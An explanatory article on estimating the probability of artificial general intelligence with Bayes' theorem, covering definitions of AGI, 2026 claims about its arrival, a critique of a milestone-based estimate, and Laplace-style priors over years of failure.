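# How likely is artificial general intelligence? Bayesian estimates and their dependence on the prior

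## What a probability of AGI means, and how Bayes' theorem changes it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. People disagree about whether and when it will be built, and forecasters usually express their answers as probabilities. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, put the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 80%. By October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, expected AGI by 2028 or perhaps 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028*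 (2026).

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, which is the probability a person holds before counting a piece of evidence. The person then adjusts that probability according to how strongly the evidence bears on the claim, and the result is the posterior. The arithmetic is quick, and most of the disagreement comes from the inputs: which event the probability is about, where the prior came from, and how much the evidence should count.

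### Possible, ever, and by when

"AGI is likely" can mean three things. The first is that AGI is possible, meaning that people could in principle build a machine that meets the definition. The second is that someone will eventually build it, which also requires civilisation to last long enough and people to keep trying. The third and most specific is that someone will build it by a given year.

AGI by 2040 implies AGI at some time, and AGI at some time implies that AGI is possible. A consistent person can therefore give 95% to "possible", 80% to "ever" and 24% to "by 2040", but can't give those numbers in the reverse order. People often argue that AGI is possible and then treat the argument as support for a date. For example, the fact that human brains are physical objects is a decent reason to think a machine could match them, but it has almost no bearing on whether one will by 2040.

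Because AGI by year X implies AGI at some time, the dated probability splits exactly into two factors:

P(by X) = P(ever) × P(by X, given ever)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks AGI has an 80% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. Their probability of AGI by 2040 is then 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, or 24%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey has this structure, with "before 2100" in place of "ever". Its median expert gave 80% to AGI before 2100 and, on the condition that this happens, a median year of 2050. It is easy to read 2050 as the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. But 0.80 × 0.50 is 0.40, so the implied probability of AGI by 2050 is 40%. To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability has to reach 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional figures were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight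 line between those points passes 62.5% around 2057. (This is rough. The expert with the median answer to one question needn't be the expert with the median answer to the other, so multiplying the two medians only approximates what a typical panelist believes.)

### A credence is a fair price for a bet

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The standard way to interpret the number is as a betting price. A person whose credence is 0.10 that someone will build AGI by 2040 considers 10 cents the fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if that happens and nothing otherwise. Odds express the same belief as the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, which here is 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9.

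Betting also explains why credences have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a person would pay 30 cents for the ticket on AGI by 2040 and 80 cents for a ticket on no AGI by 2040. She would then pay $1.10 for two tickets that together return $1 whatever happens.

The fair price of a bet on AGI is a thought experiment, because real bets would be a poor measure of anyone's credence. The stake would be tied up for years, and nobody knows what a dollar will be worth to the winner in a world with AGI.

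Davidson describes his probabilities of AGI as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". Such credences can't be measured the way an insurer measures the yearly risk of a house fire, by counting houses, because nobody can count the histories in which AI research ran until 2040 and see how many produced AGI. If AGI arrived in 2035, that wouldn't refute someone who had given it a 10% chance. A forecaster's record can be checked over many claims, since about a tenth of the things she gave 10% should come true, but even that check is weak for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

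### Bayes' theorem

Write H for a claim and E for a piece of evidence. P(H | E) is the probability of H given that E has happened. Bayes' theorem is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, is P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H).

Let H be "someone builds AGI by 2040", with a prior of 10%, and let E be the arrival of some research milestone by 2030. Suppose E had a 60% chance of happening if H is true and a 3% chance if H is false. The numerator in Bayes' theorem is then 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.060, and the denominator is 0.060 + 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.087. Dividing gives 0.69, so the milestone raises the probability of AGI by 2040 from 10% to 69%.

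The odds form does the same job with less writing:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 0.60 / 0.03 = 20. The prior odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111, and multiplying them by 20 gives posterior odds of 2.22. Odds of x correspond to a probability of x / (1 + x), so the posterior probability is 2.22 / 3.22 = 0.69.

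Evidence changes the odds only through its likelihood ratio. A milestone that astonishes everyone should still leave the odds unchanged if it was just as probable in a world where AGI is a century away as in one where it is near, because its likelihood ratio is then 1. Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own ratio, provided that ratio takes into account the evidence already counted.

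The posterior also depends heavily on the prior. The same milestone, with its likelihood ratio of 20, raises a prior of 1% to 17% and a prior of 50% to 95%. Someone who started at 1% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 220 to reach 69%.

A probability is a prior or a posterior relative to a particular piece of evidence. Davidson calls his figure a prior because he wants readers to update it on detailed facts about AI progress, which he deliberately leaves out. He notes that strictly speaking it is a posterior, because it already takes into account the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020.

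Two people can agree on the probability of AGI by 2040 and still disagree about whether it will ever arrive if 2040 passes without it. Suppose Ana gives 80% to AGI ever arriving and 30% to its coming by 2040 if it does. Ben gives 30% and 80% respectively, so both give 24% to AGI by 2040. If AGI never arrives, its absence by 2040 is certain. If it does arrive at some time, Ana gives a 70% chance to its absence by 2040, and Ben gives 20%. The likelihood ratio for AGI ever arriving is therefore 0.7 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben. If 2040 passes without AGI, Bayes' theorem lowers Ana's odds that it will ever arrive from 4 to 2.8, a probability of 74%, and Ben's from 0.43 to 0.086, a probability of 8%.

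### What counts as AGI

The word "AGI" doesn't specify what would count as achieving it. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the people who offer them. If they are right, a probability of AGI has no clear meaning unless the forecaster defines the term. Below are two definitions that forecasters have used, along with the one in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as Hanna and Bender quote it.

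| Definition | Which tasks | How well | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Virtually any cognitive task | As well as any human | No more than a human would cost |
| Forecasting Research Institute, for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 standards | Running cost up to 5 times that of equivalent human labour |
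| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | None stated |

These differences affect which systems count as AGI. A system that could do everything a person can, but at three times the person's wage, would pass the panel's cost test and fail Davidson's. A system that outperformed nine accountants in ten, but not the best accountant, could count as AGI for the panel, while Davidson's "any human" seems to rule it out. However, the panel requires a commercially available system, so a model that a company kept to itself would not qualify, however good it was. For the panel's forecast, AGI exists when more than half of the panelists agree that it does.

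ARC Prize, an organisation that builds reasoning tests for AI, bases its definition on learning instead. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could know how to do every existing job and still not meet this definition if it had needed a thousand times as much practice as a person.

Choices like these can move survey medians by decades, so a probability quoted without its definition is close to useless.

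### Whether anyone has built it

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that in his own view the company had reached AGI, though he left it to users to judge whether Astra qualifies (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, then wrote that "AGI has arrived". Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out, so their statements can't settle whether a forecast of AGI has come true.

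Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes a more precise case for "yes". He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general, if barely articulate. On that view, AGI came with language models, as he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already said in a 2023 essay. The argument is coherent, but it depends on leaving out the words "as well as a human", which are part of the forecasting definitions.

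Most of the other researchers on record say no, for quite different reasons. ARC Prize found that Astra scored 62.7% on its ARC-AGI-3 puzzles under the standard set-up and 99.9% under one adapted to OpenAI's models. In the adapted set-up, at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicts that people will find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that no definition is stable enough to judge by, which counts against a confident "no" almost as much as against a "yes".

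In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, denied that this meant AGI had arrived, since AGI wouldn't have needed the mathematician to guide the work. Whether the objection succeeds depends on the definition of AGI. On Marcus's account, the model could not guide the proof but one human could, which counts against AGI in Davidson's sense of matching any human. It is only weak evidence against AGI by the panel's standard of a 90th-percentile professional, who could not have guided the proof either.

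Hassabis, who puts AGI two or three years away, uses an even stricter standard. He proposes giving an AI only the science known before 1901 and seeing whether it can derive Einstein's 1905 papers unprompted (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). Nearly every human would fail that test, so his "not yet" is compatible with AGI having already arrived under an easier definition.

The evidence suggests that the two forecasting definitions have not yet been met. OpenAI's figures for Astra, collected by the AGI Society, include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Benchmark scores don't measure the share of a job that a system can do, but these are hard to reconcile with an ability to do 90% of the tasks in every desk occupation. It is also doubtful that Davidson's cost condition has been met. The run that scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000, enough to pay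 human testers for more than a thousand completed games at ARC Prize's rates, including bonuses. The definition in OpenAI's charter is harder to judge because nobody has measured "most economically valuable work".

Forecasting sites that define their terms in advance had not recorded the arrival of AGI by the summer either. In July 2026, before Astra's release, both AGI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, were still open. Its users' central estimate was September 2027 for a "weakly general" system and November 2030 for a general one.

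The definition of AGI affects the calculation because the absence of AGI so far is evidence, and some estimates rest on little else. Davidson's 8% is the probability of AGI by 2036 given that none existed at the end of 2020. Someone who keeps his definition and thinks it is still unmet can count the years since then as further failures. For someone who agrees with Agüera y Arcas that AGI already exists, the failures ended some years ago and the probability of AGI "ever" is 1. The prior and the record of failure should use the same definition. Decades without a machine that matches any human at everything, for the same money, are much less surprising than decades without one that is merely general, so they should lower the estimate by less.

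## Building an estimate from AI milestones

Bayes' theorem can be applied to AI's successes in the same way as to the years without AGI. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) applied it to seven AI milestones from 1996 to 2017 and estimated an 83% probability that AGI, which they describe as surpassing human intelligence, will come. They presented this as a measurement to replace the opinions they found in the rest of the literature.

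The 83% figure is now a historical example. It has no date attached, and its evidence stops in 2017. But Lara and colleagues printed nearly every intermediate value, so a reader can rebuild the calculation and see where the figure comes from.

### Pólya's pattern

Lara and colleagues start from George Pólya, a mathematician who studied how people come to believe a conjecture before anyone has proved it. His basic pattern is that if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible. Bayes' theorem supplies the amount. When A implies B, P(B | A) is 1, so

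P(A | B) = P(A) / P(B)

Confirming a consequence of a conjecture raises the conjecture's probability from 20% to 80% if the consequence had a prior probability of 25%, but only to 25% if the consequence had a prior probability of 80%.

The gain is zero if B was certain anyway. *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, from Bayesian Spectacles, gives the example of trains that run every 15 minutes on Mondays. If they run that often every day, seeing them do so is no evidence that today is Monday. Lara and colleagues cite Pólya's version of this rule but ignore it in their own calculation.

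AGI also doesn't strictly imply any particular milestone. People could have built AGI without working on chess, for example. So P(B | A) is below 1, and the calculation needs a full likelihood ratio for each milestone.

### Rebuilding the table

Lara and colleagues list nine abilities they associate with general intelligence. They give each a starting score of 50%, on the grounds that no theorem or law of nature rules AGI out. They then raise an ability's score for each milestone they think bears on it.

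Integration, the ability to build a higher intelligence out of simpler parts, starts with a score of 50%, or odds of 1. A DeepMind system that learned Atari games in 2014 raises the score to 75%, or odds of 3. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, raises it to 92.3%, or odds of 12. The two milestones multiply the odds by 3 and then by 4. Dividing each score's odds by the previous odds gives the factors for the whole table.

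| Ability | Factors, in order | Final odds | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 3 × 4 | 12 | 92.3% |
| Problem solving | 5.67 × 4 × 5.67 × 9 × 5.67 × 49 | about 321,000 | 99.9997% |
| Learning | 9 × 5.67 × 19 | 969 | 99.90% |
| Creativity | 5.67 × 5.67 × 19 × 3 × 3 | 5,491 | 99.98% |
| Seeking purposes | 3 × 3 × 5.67 × 3 | 153 | 99.35% |
| Reasoning | 3 × 3 × 4 × 5.67 | 204 | 99.51% |
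| Initiative in finding problems | none | 1 | 50% |
| Overcoming apparent contradictions | none | 1 | 50% |
| Resolving ambiguous language | 1.5 | 1.5 | 60% |

(One printed value, 0.999945 for creativity after the poker program Libratus, fits only if it is a misprint for 0.99945.)

The table contains only seven different factors: 1.5, 3, 4, 5.67, 9, 19 and 49. Each equals q / (1 − q) for a round value of q, respectively 0.60, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. So for each milestone and ability, Lara and colleagues seem to have chosen q as the probability of the milestone if AGI is coming, and used 1 − q as its probability if AGI is not coming.

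That subtraction is unjustified because the two likelihoods are probabilities of the same event under different hypotheses, so they needn't add up to 1. Suppose the chance of rain in Bergen tomorrow is 70% whether or not anyone ever builds AGI. The likelihood ratio should then be 1, and rain should leave the odds of AGI unchanged. The subtraction rule instead sets the chance of rain without AGI at 30%, so rain would more than double the odds of AGI.

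On a more charitable reading, q is how confident a person should be after seeing that one milestone, having started at 50%. The factors are the same, but q is then a conclusion, and Lara and colleagues don't show the likelihoods that would support it.

### From nine scores to 83%

The 83% is the plain average of the nine final scores. They add up to 7.51, and 7.51 / 9 is 0.834.

If each score is the probability that machines can have that ability, 7.51 is the number of abilities they should expect machines to have. It isn't the probability of having all nine. If AGI needs all nine and they are independent, that probability is the product of the scores:

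0.923 × 0.999997 × 0.9990 × 0.9998 × 0.9935 × 0.9951 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.14

The nine abilities are probably not independent, and multiplying the probabilities of required steps introduces other errors. But however the abilities are related, the chance of having all nine can't exceed the lowest single score, which is 50%.

Each score may instead be a probability of AGI itself, based on the evidence about one ability. If the evidence behind the nine scores were independent, Bayes' theorem would multiply their factors together, giving odds of about a billion billion to one. Some games, a quiz show and one theorem don't justify that much confidence, so the factors must be too large, or must overlap, or both.

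The starting value of 50% matters as well. Here is the same calculation with the same factors, begun from lower priors.

| Starting score for every ability | Integration (factor 12) | Average of the nine | Product of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 48% | about 1 in 17 million |
| 10% | 57.1% | 65% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 92.3% | 83% | 14% |

The estimate for integration ranges from unlikely to near-certain depending on the prior. The estimate for problem solving barely changes, because a factor of 321,000 overwhelms any of these priors, so any disagreement has to be about the factor. "No law of nature forbids it" is a weak reason for a 50% prior, since the same is true of a city on Mars. Corfield (2001), in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, accepts part of a similar complaint about Bayesian versions of Pólya, namely that everything rests on the priors and it is very hard to say how even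 an expert should set them.

### What if AGI never comes?

A sound version of the calculation would start with the probability of each milestone in a world that never gets AGI. For Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the factor of 5.67 on problem solving amounts to a probability of 85% if AGI is coming and 15% if it isn't. But Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and a civilisation that never built AGI could easily have built fast chess computers. If the second probability is 80% instead of 15%, the factor falls to 1.06, which raises a score of 50% to 51.5%.

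Mazur (2012) argues in *Is it plausible?* that proving a special case of a conjecture usually makes the whole conjecture more plausible. But if the proof works only because of what is special about the case, it may add no support or even count against the general claim. The same applies to AI milestones. Deep Blue's method relied on chess having fixed rules and hiding nothing from either player, so its success may not make general intelligence more plausible.

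Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster, warns against judging a milestone by how hard the task is for people in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Tasks that are very hard for people can be easy for machines, and the reverse, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. In a world without AGI, a narrow machine may still manage a task that defeats nearly every human.

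### Counting the same progress twice

The rebuilt table contains 25 factors, and 11 of them come from AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero. Lara and colleagues defend counting the two systems separately because they think each supplies different evidence. AlphaZero does add some new evidence, since it learned without human games, but anyone who had seen AlphaGo win in 2016 had good reason to expect a better system from the same laboratory soon afterwards. Once a forecaster has counted AlphaGo's win, AlphaZero's likelihood ratio should be much closer to 1.

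The same problem arises with mathematics in 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) lists a run of results: the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May, the Navier–Stokes problem in September, 706 results that OpenAI released at once in October, and the Riemann hypothesis in November. These probably share a cause, so it would be a mistake to treat them as four independent pieces of evidence.

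Let M be the claim that existing methods can make AI superb at mathematics that a computer can check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M has a 90% chance of being true if AGI is coming and a 30% chance if it never comes. Suppose also that each of the four results had a 60% chance if M is true and a 5% chance if it is false, and that they tell us about AGI only by way of M. The first result then has these likelihoods:

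- if AGI comes: 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.545
- if AGI never comes: 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.215

The likelihood ratio for one theorem is about 2.5. The ratio for all four together is 3.0, not the 41 or so that comes from multiplying their separate ratios, because any number of theorems can at most make M certain, and M has a ratio of only 0.90 / 0.30 = 3. After the first theorem or two, a forecaster would learn more from an AI that could run a small business for a year than from another theorem.

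### Disappointments

Lara and colleagues' seven milestones are all successes, and their scale starts at 50% and only goes up. But if reaching a milestone would raise the probability of AGI, failing to reach it on time must lower that probability. For a milestone with a 60% chance of being reached on time if AGI is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't, success multiplies the odds of AGI by 2, and failure multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.70, or about 0.57.

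AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small site that tracks high-profile public predictions, had settled five by September 2026. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as predicted. But it hadn't made radiologists obsolete, written 90% of code by 2025, or become smarter than any human by the end of that year, and AI agents hadn't joined the workforce in 2025. With the likelihoods above, one hit and four misses multiply the odds by 2 × 0.57⁴, or about a fifth.

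That is far too harsh, though, because a 60% chance was never reasonable for predictions this bold. If AI had a 5% chance of surpassing every human by the end of 2025 in a world where AGI is coming, and a 2% chance otherwise, the miss multiplies the odds of AGI by 0.95 / 0.98 = 0.97. Pessimistic predictions have failed too. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt publicly bet that AI wouldn't soon write a paper good enough for a prestigious journal, and that he has conceded.

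Choosing milestones after they happen causes a related error. Suppose AI has an independent 10% chance of reaching each of 20 famous targets this year, even if AGI never comes. The chance that it reaches at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Someone who waits to see which target AI reaches and then assigns it a likelihood of 10% badly overstates the evidence.

### The Riemann hypothesis as evidence

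In Lara and colleagues' scheme, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would raise the average only from 83.45% to 83.49% if it got the same factors that they gave to EQP, a program that proved an open conjecture in algebra in 1996. The increase is small because the scores for problem solving, creativity and reasoning are already almost 1.

It works better to set the likelihoods directly. The claim is that AGI eventually arrives, and the alternative is that it never does. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. There are seven of these problems, including Navier–Stokes and Riemann, each with a $1 million prize. The 10% must equal the average of the two likelihoods, weighted by the prior. For someone with a prior of 50%, the likelihoods must add up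 to 20%, which very different pairs of likelihoods can do.

| | Chance if AGI comes | Chance if AGI never comes | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 11% | 9% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Believer | 18% | 2% | 9 | 90% |

The sceptic and the believer had the same prior and were equally surprised by the proof. They still end up 35 points apart.

A sceptic can point to the help the AI had. Marcus stresses that Levent Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician who also knows AI well, guided the work for months. Nobody has yet drawn general lessons from the enormous proof. Mathematics also suits AI because a computer can check every step. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The problem may also have been close to being solved anyway, since Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 900-page draft of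 a rival proof written without AI, though he says it is far from ready.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, makes the believer's case in a statement that appears in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He argues that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign to watch for, which answers the worry about picking milestones afterwards. He also expects the methods to generalise to anything that can be tested, including AI research. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so Claude did more than routine work.

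Some sceptics had in effect set their likelihoods beforehand. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a round of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel from August and September 2025, found that people with low forecasts often doubted that the current kind of AI could solve a Millennium problem, because they thought it would take deep conceptual breakthroughs. Anyone who believed that should now revise their estimate substantially. It is sometimes correct to decide afterwards that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than it looked, but a person who explains away every milestone like this will never update on any of them.

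The panel's forecasts are harder to use than the reasons behind them. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027. Mayland gave 2%, mainly because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. A low forecast may therefore mainly reflect the prize rules rather than what AI can do.

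Even so, a ratio of 9 is hard to defend for the claim that AGI *ever* arrives. AGI might never arrive because it is too difficult, or because a catastrophe or a lasting ban stops the work first. If the interruption comes after 2026, AI up to that point looks much the same as in a world that gets AGI, and it is about as likely to have proved the Riemann hypothesis. If such worlds make up half of the probability of "never", the chance of the proof given "never" is at least about half its chance given "ever", so the ratio can't be much above 2.

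Anyone who had already counted that year's earlier results should use a still smaller ratio. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that, the night before the Riemann news, a dinner companion asked him whether a proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

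The proof is probably better evidence about when AGI will come than about whether it will, because it arrived much earlier than expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The median forecast on a Metaculus (2024) question about when AI would solve any Millennium problem was December 2035, though only 17 people had forecast and the AI had to work independently.

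Splitting "AGI comes" into two periods lets the early date affect the estimate. The priors and likelihoods below are again invented, but consistent with the superforecasters' 10%.

| | Prior | Chance of the proof | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2040 | 30% | 20% | 0.06 | 60% |
| AGI after 2040 | 50% | 6% | 0.03 | 30% |
| AGI never | 20% | 5% | 0.01 | 10% |

The probability that AGI ever arrives rises from 80% to 90%, while the probability that it arrives by 2040 doubles. A reader who thinks the proof was nearly as likely if AGI comes after 2040 as if it comes by then can replace the 6% with, say, 15%. The probability of AGI by 2040 then rises only to 41%.

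## Building an estimate from the years without AGI

Estimating the chance of AGI from milestones requires the probability of each milestone in a world that never gets AGI, and nobody knows those probabilities well. Another approach avoids this problem by ignoring what AI can do. The forecaster counts the years in which people tried and failed to build AGI, and uses only that record to estimate how likely they are to succeed in the next few years.

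### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows about the universe is that it has risen every day so far.

An observer who has seen three sunrises in three days shouldn't be certain of a fourth, even though the sun has risen on 100% of those days. Laplace supposed that the sun has a fixed chance p of rising each day, and that the observer starts out thinking every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. Her credence in the first sunrise is the average of those values, 50%. After each sunrise, she uses Bayes' theorem to shift her credence towards higher values of p. For example, the first sunrise is nine times as probable if p is 0.9 as if p is 0.1, so seeing it multiplies the odds of 0.9 against 0.1 by 9.

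Call each occasion on which the event could happen a trial. After s successes in n trials, the average of the updated values is

P(success on the next trial) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure, and then taking the share of successes.

Davidson first applies the rule to AGI with a calendar year as the trial. He starts the count in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of effort and no success, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed too, the chance for 2022 was 1/67, and so on. The chance of 16 more failures in a row, up to the end of 2036, is

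65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 0.80

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That leaves 16/81, or 20%, for AGI by 2036. (Davidson prints one factor too many in this product, but his 20% is right.)

### The same rule in 1956

A 20% chance by 2036 doesn't look absurd, but the same rule would have given far higher chances at Dartmouth in 1956. With no trials yet observed, it would have put the chance of AGI at 50% in the first year, 10/11 (91%) in the first ten years, and 98.5% in the 64 years to 2020.

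In a later essay, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson illustrates the problem with the Gherkin, a London office tower completed in 2003. Laplace's rule gives a new tower a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year, because it leaves out the excellent reasons engineers had beforehand to think a collapse much less likely. Applied to AGI, it leaves out the common knowledge that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in a year. Decades of failure reduce the resulting error but don't eliminate it, so Davidson considers the 20% too high as well.

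The early figures also depend on the length of a trial. If a trial is two years, the first decade contains five trials and the chance of AGI within it is 5/6, or 83%. If a trial is one month, the decade contains 120 trials and the chance is 120/121, or 99%.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, use a story about two seismologists to explain the problem. Their region has had no earthquake for a decade, and they want the chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets 2/3. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. They have the same data but unknowingly began with different priors. Before any data, Ada's method gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2, and Byron's gave it 1/11.

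By the end of 2020, the length of a trial no longer made much difference to the estimate for AGI. The probability of AGI by 2036 was 19.5% with two-year trials, 19.8% with one-year trials and 20.0% with one-month trials. The choice of 50% as the first-trial probability had a much larger effect.

### A prior with two adjustable numbers

Laplace's assumption that every value of p is equally likely is called the uniform prior. It belongs to a family, the beta distributions, in which the weight on each value of p is proportional to

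p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The numbers a and b act as counts of imaginary successes and failures, which Davidson calls virtual successes and virtual failures. A real failure has probability 1 − p, so Bayes' theorem multiplies the weight on each p by 1 − p, which adds 1 to b. After n failures the average value of p is a / (a + b + n), so this is also the chance of success on the next trial.

Before any trials the chance is a / (a + b). Write this first-trial probability as 1/N, and write v for the number of virtual successes, a. Dividing the top and bottom of a / (a + b + n) by v gives the general rule:

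P(success on the next trial) = 1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, v = 1. Two other standard priors also give success and failure equal weight at the start, but under them failure lowers the estimated probability of success more.

| Prior | Virtual successes | Virtual failures | Chance in 2021, after 64 failures | AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 1/66 | 20% |
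| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/130 | 11% |
| Haldane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Davidson's central choice for yearly trials | 1 | 299 | 1/364 | 4.2% |

The Jeffreys prior puts extra weight on values of p near 0 and near 1. The Haldane prior is the limiting case, with all the weight on 0 and 1, so a single failure rules out any future success. It gives the same estimate as the naive method of taking the share of past successes, and is not useful for something that nobody has yet done.

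With one virtual success, the probabilities for a run of years are easy to calculate. The chance that the next trial fails is (N + n − 1) / (N + n). Over m trials the factors cancel as before, leaving (N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1) for failure throughout. The chance of success within m more trials is therefore

m / (N + n + m − 1)

For AGI by 2036 as of the end of 2020, n is 64 and m is 16:

- N = 2: 16 / 81 = 20%
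- N = 100: 16 / 179 = 8.9%
- N = 300: 16 / 379 = 4.2%

The largest difference between these estimates comes from N, which Davidson sets by comparing AGI with other ambitious projects. With one virtual success, the prior gives a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. For yearly trials starting in 1956, choosing N = 300 therefore means giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years.

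Choosing N to suit the trial length also fixes the seismologists' problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years of AI research. With yearly trials she needs 20 / (N + 19) = 0.10, so N is 181. With monthly trials she needs 240 / (N + 239) = 0.10, so N is 2,161. As of the end of 2020, her probability of AGI by 2036 is 16/260 with yearly trials and 192/3,120 with monthly trials, which both come to 6.2%.

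### How much a failure should count

The number of virtual successes determines how far a forecaster's estimate moves from her first-trial probability as years pass without AGI. Davidson illustrates this with a forecaster who starts by giving each year a 1 in 100 chance of producing AGI.

| Virtual successes | Next year's chance after 50 failures | After 100 failures | AGI by 2036 (N = 100) | AGI by 2036 (N = 300) |
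|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 | 11% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 | 14% | 5.1% |

(The last two columns again start from the end of 2020.)

A very low number suits someone who thinks AGI must be either very easy or very hard. Fifty failures rule out "very easy", so her estimate falls sharply. If she already knows the difficulty from many similar projects, a very high number is appropriate, because she learns almost nothing from further failures. In the limit, her estimate stays the same even after 10,000 years of failure.

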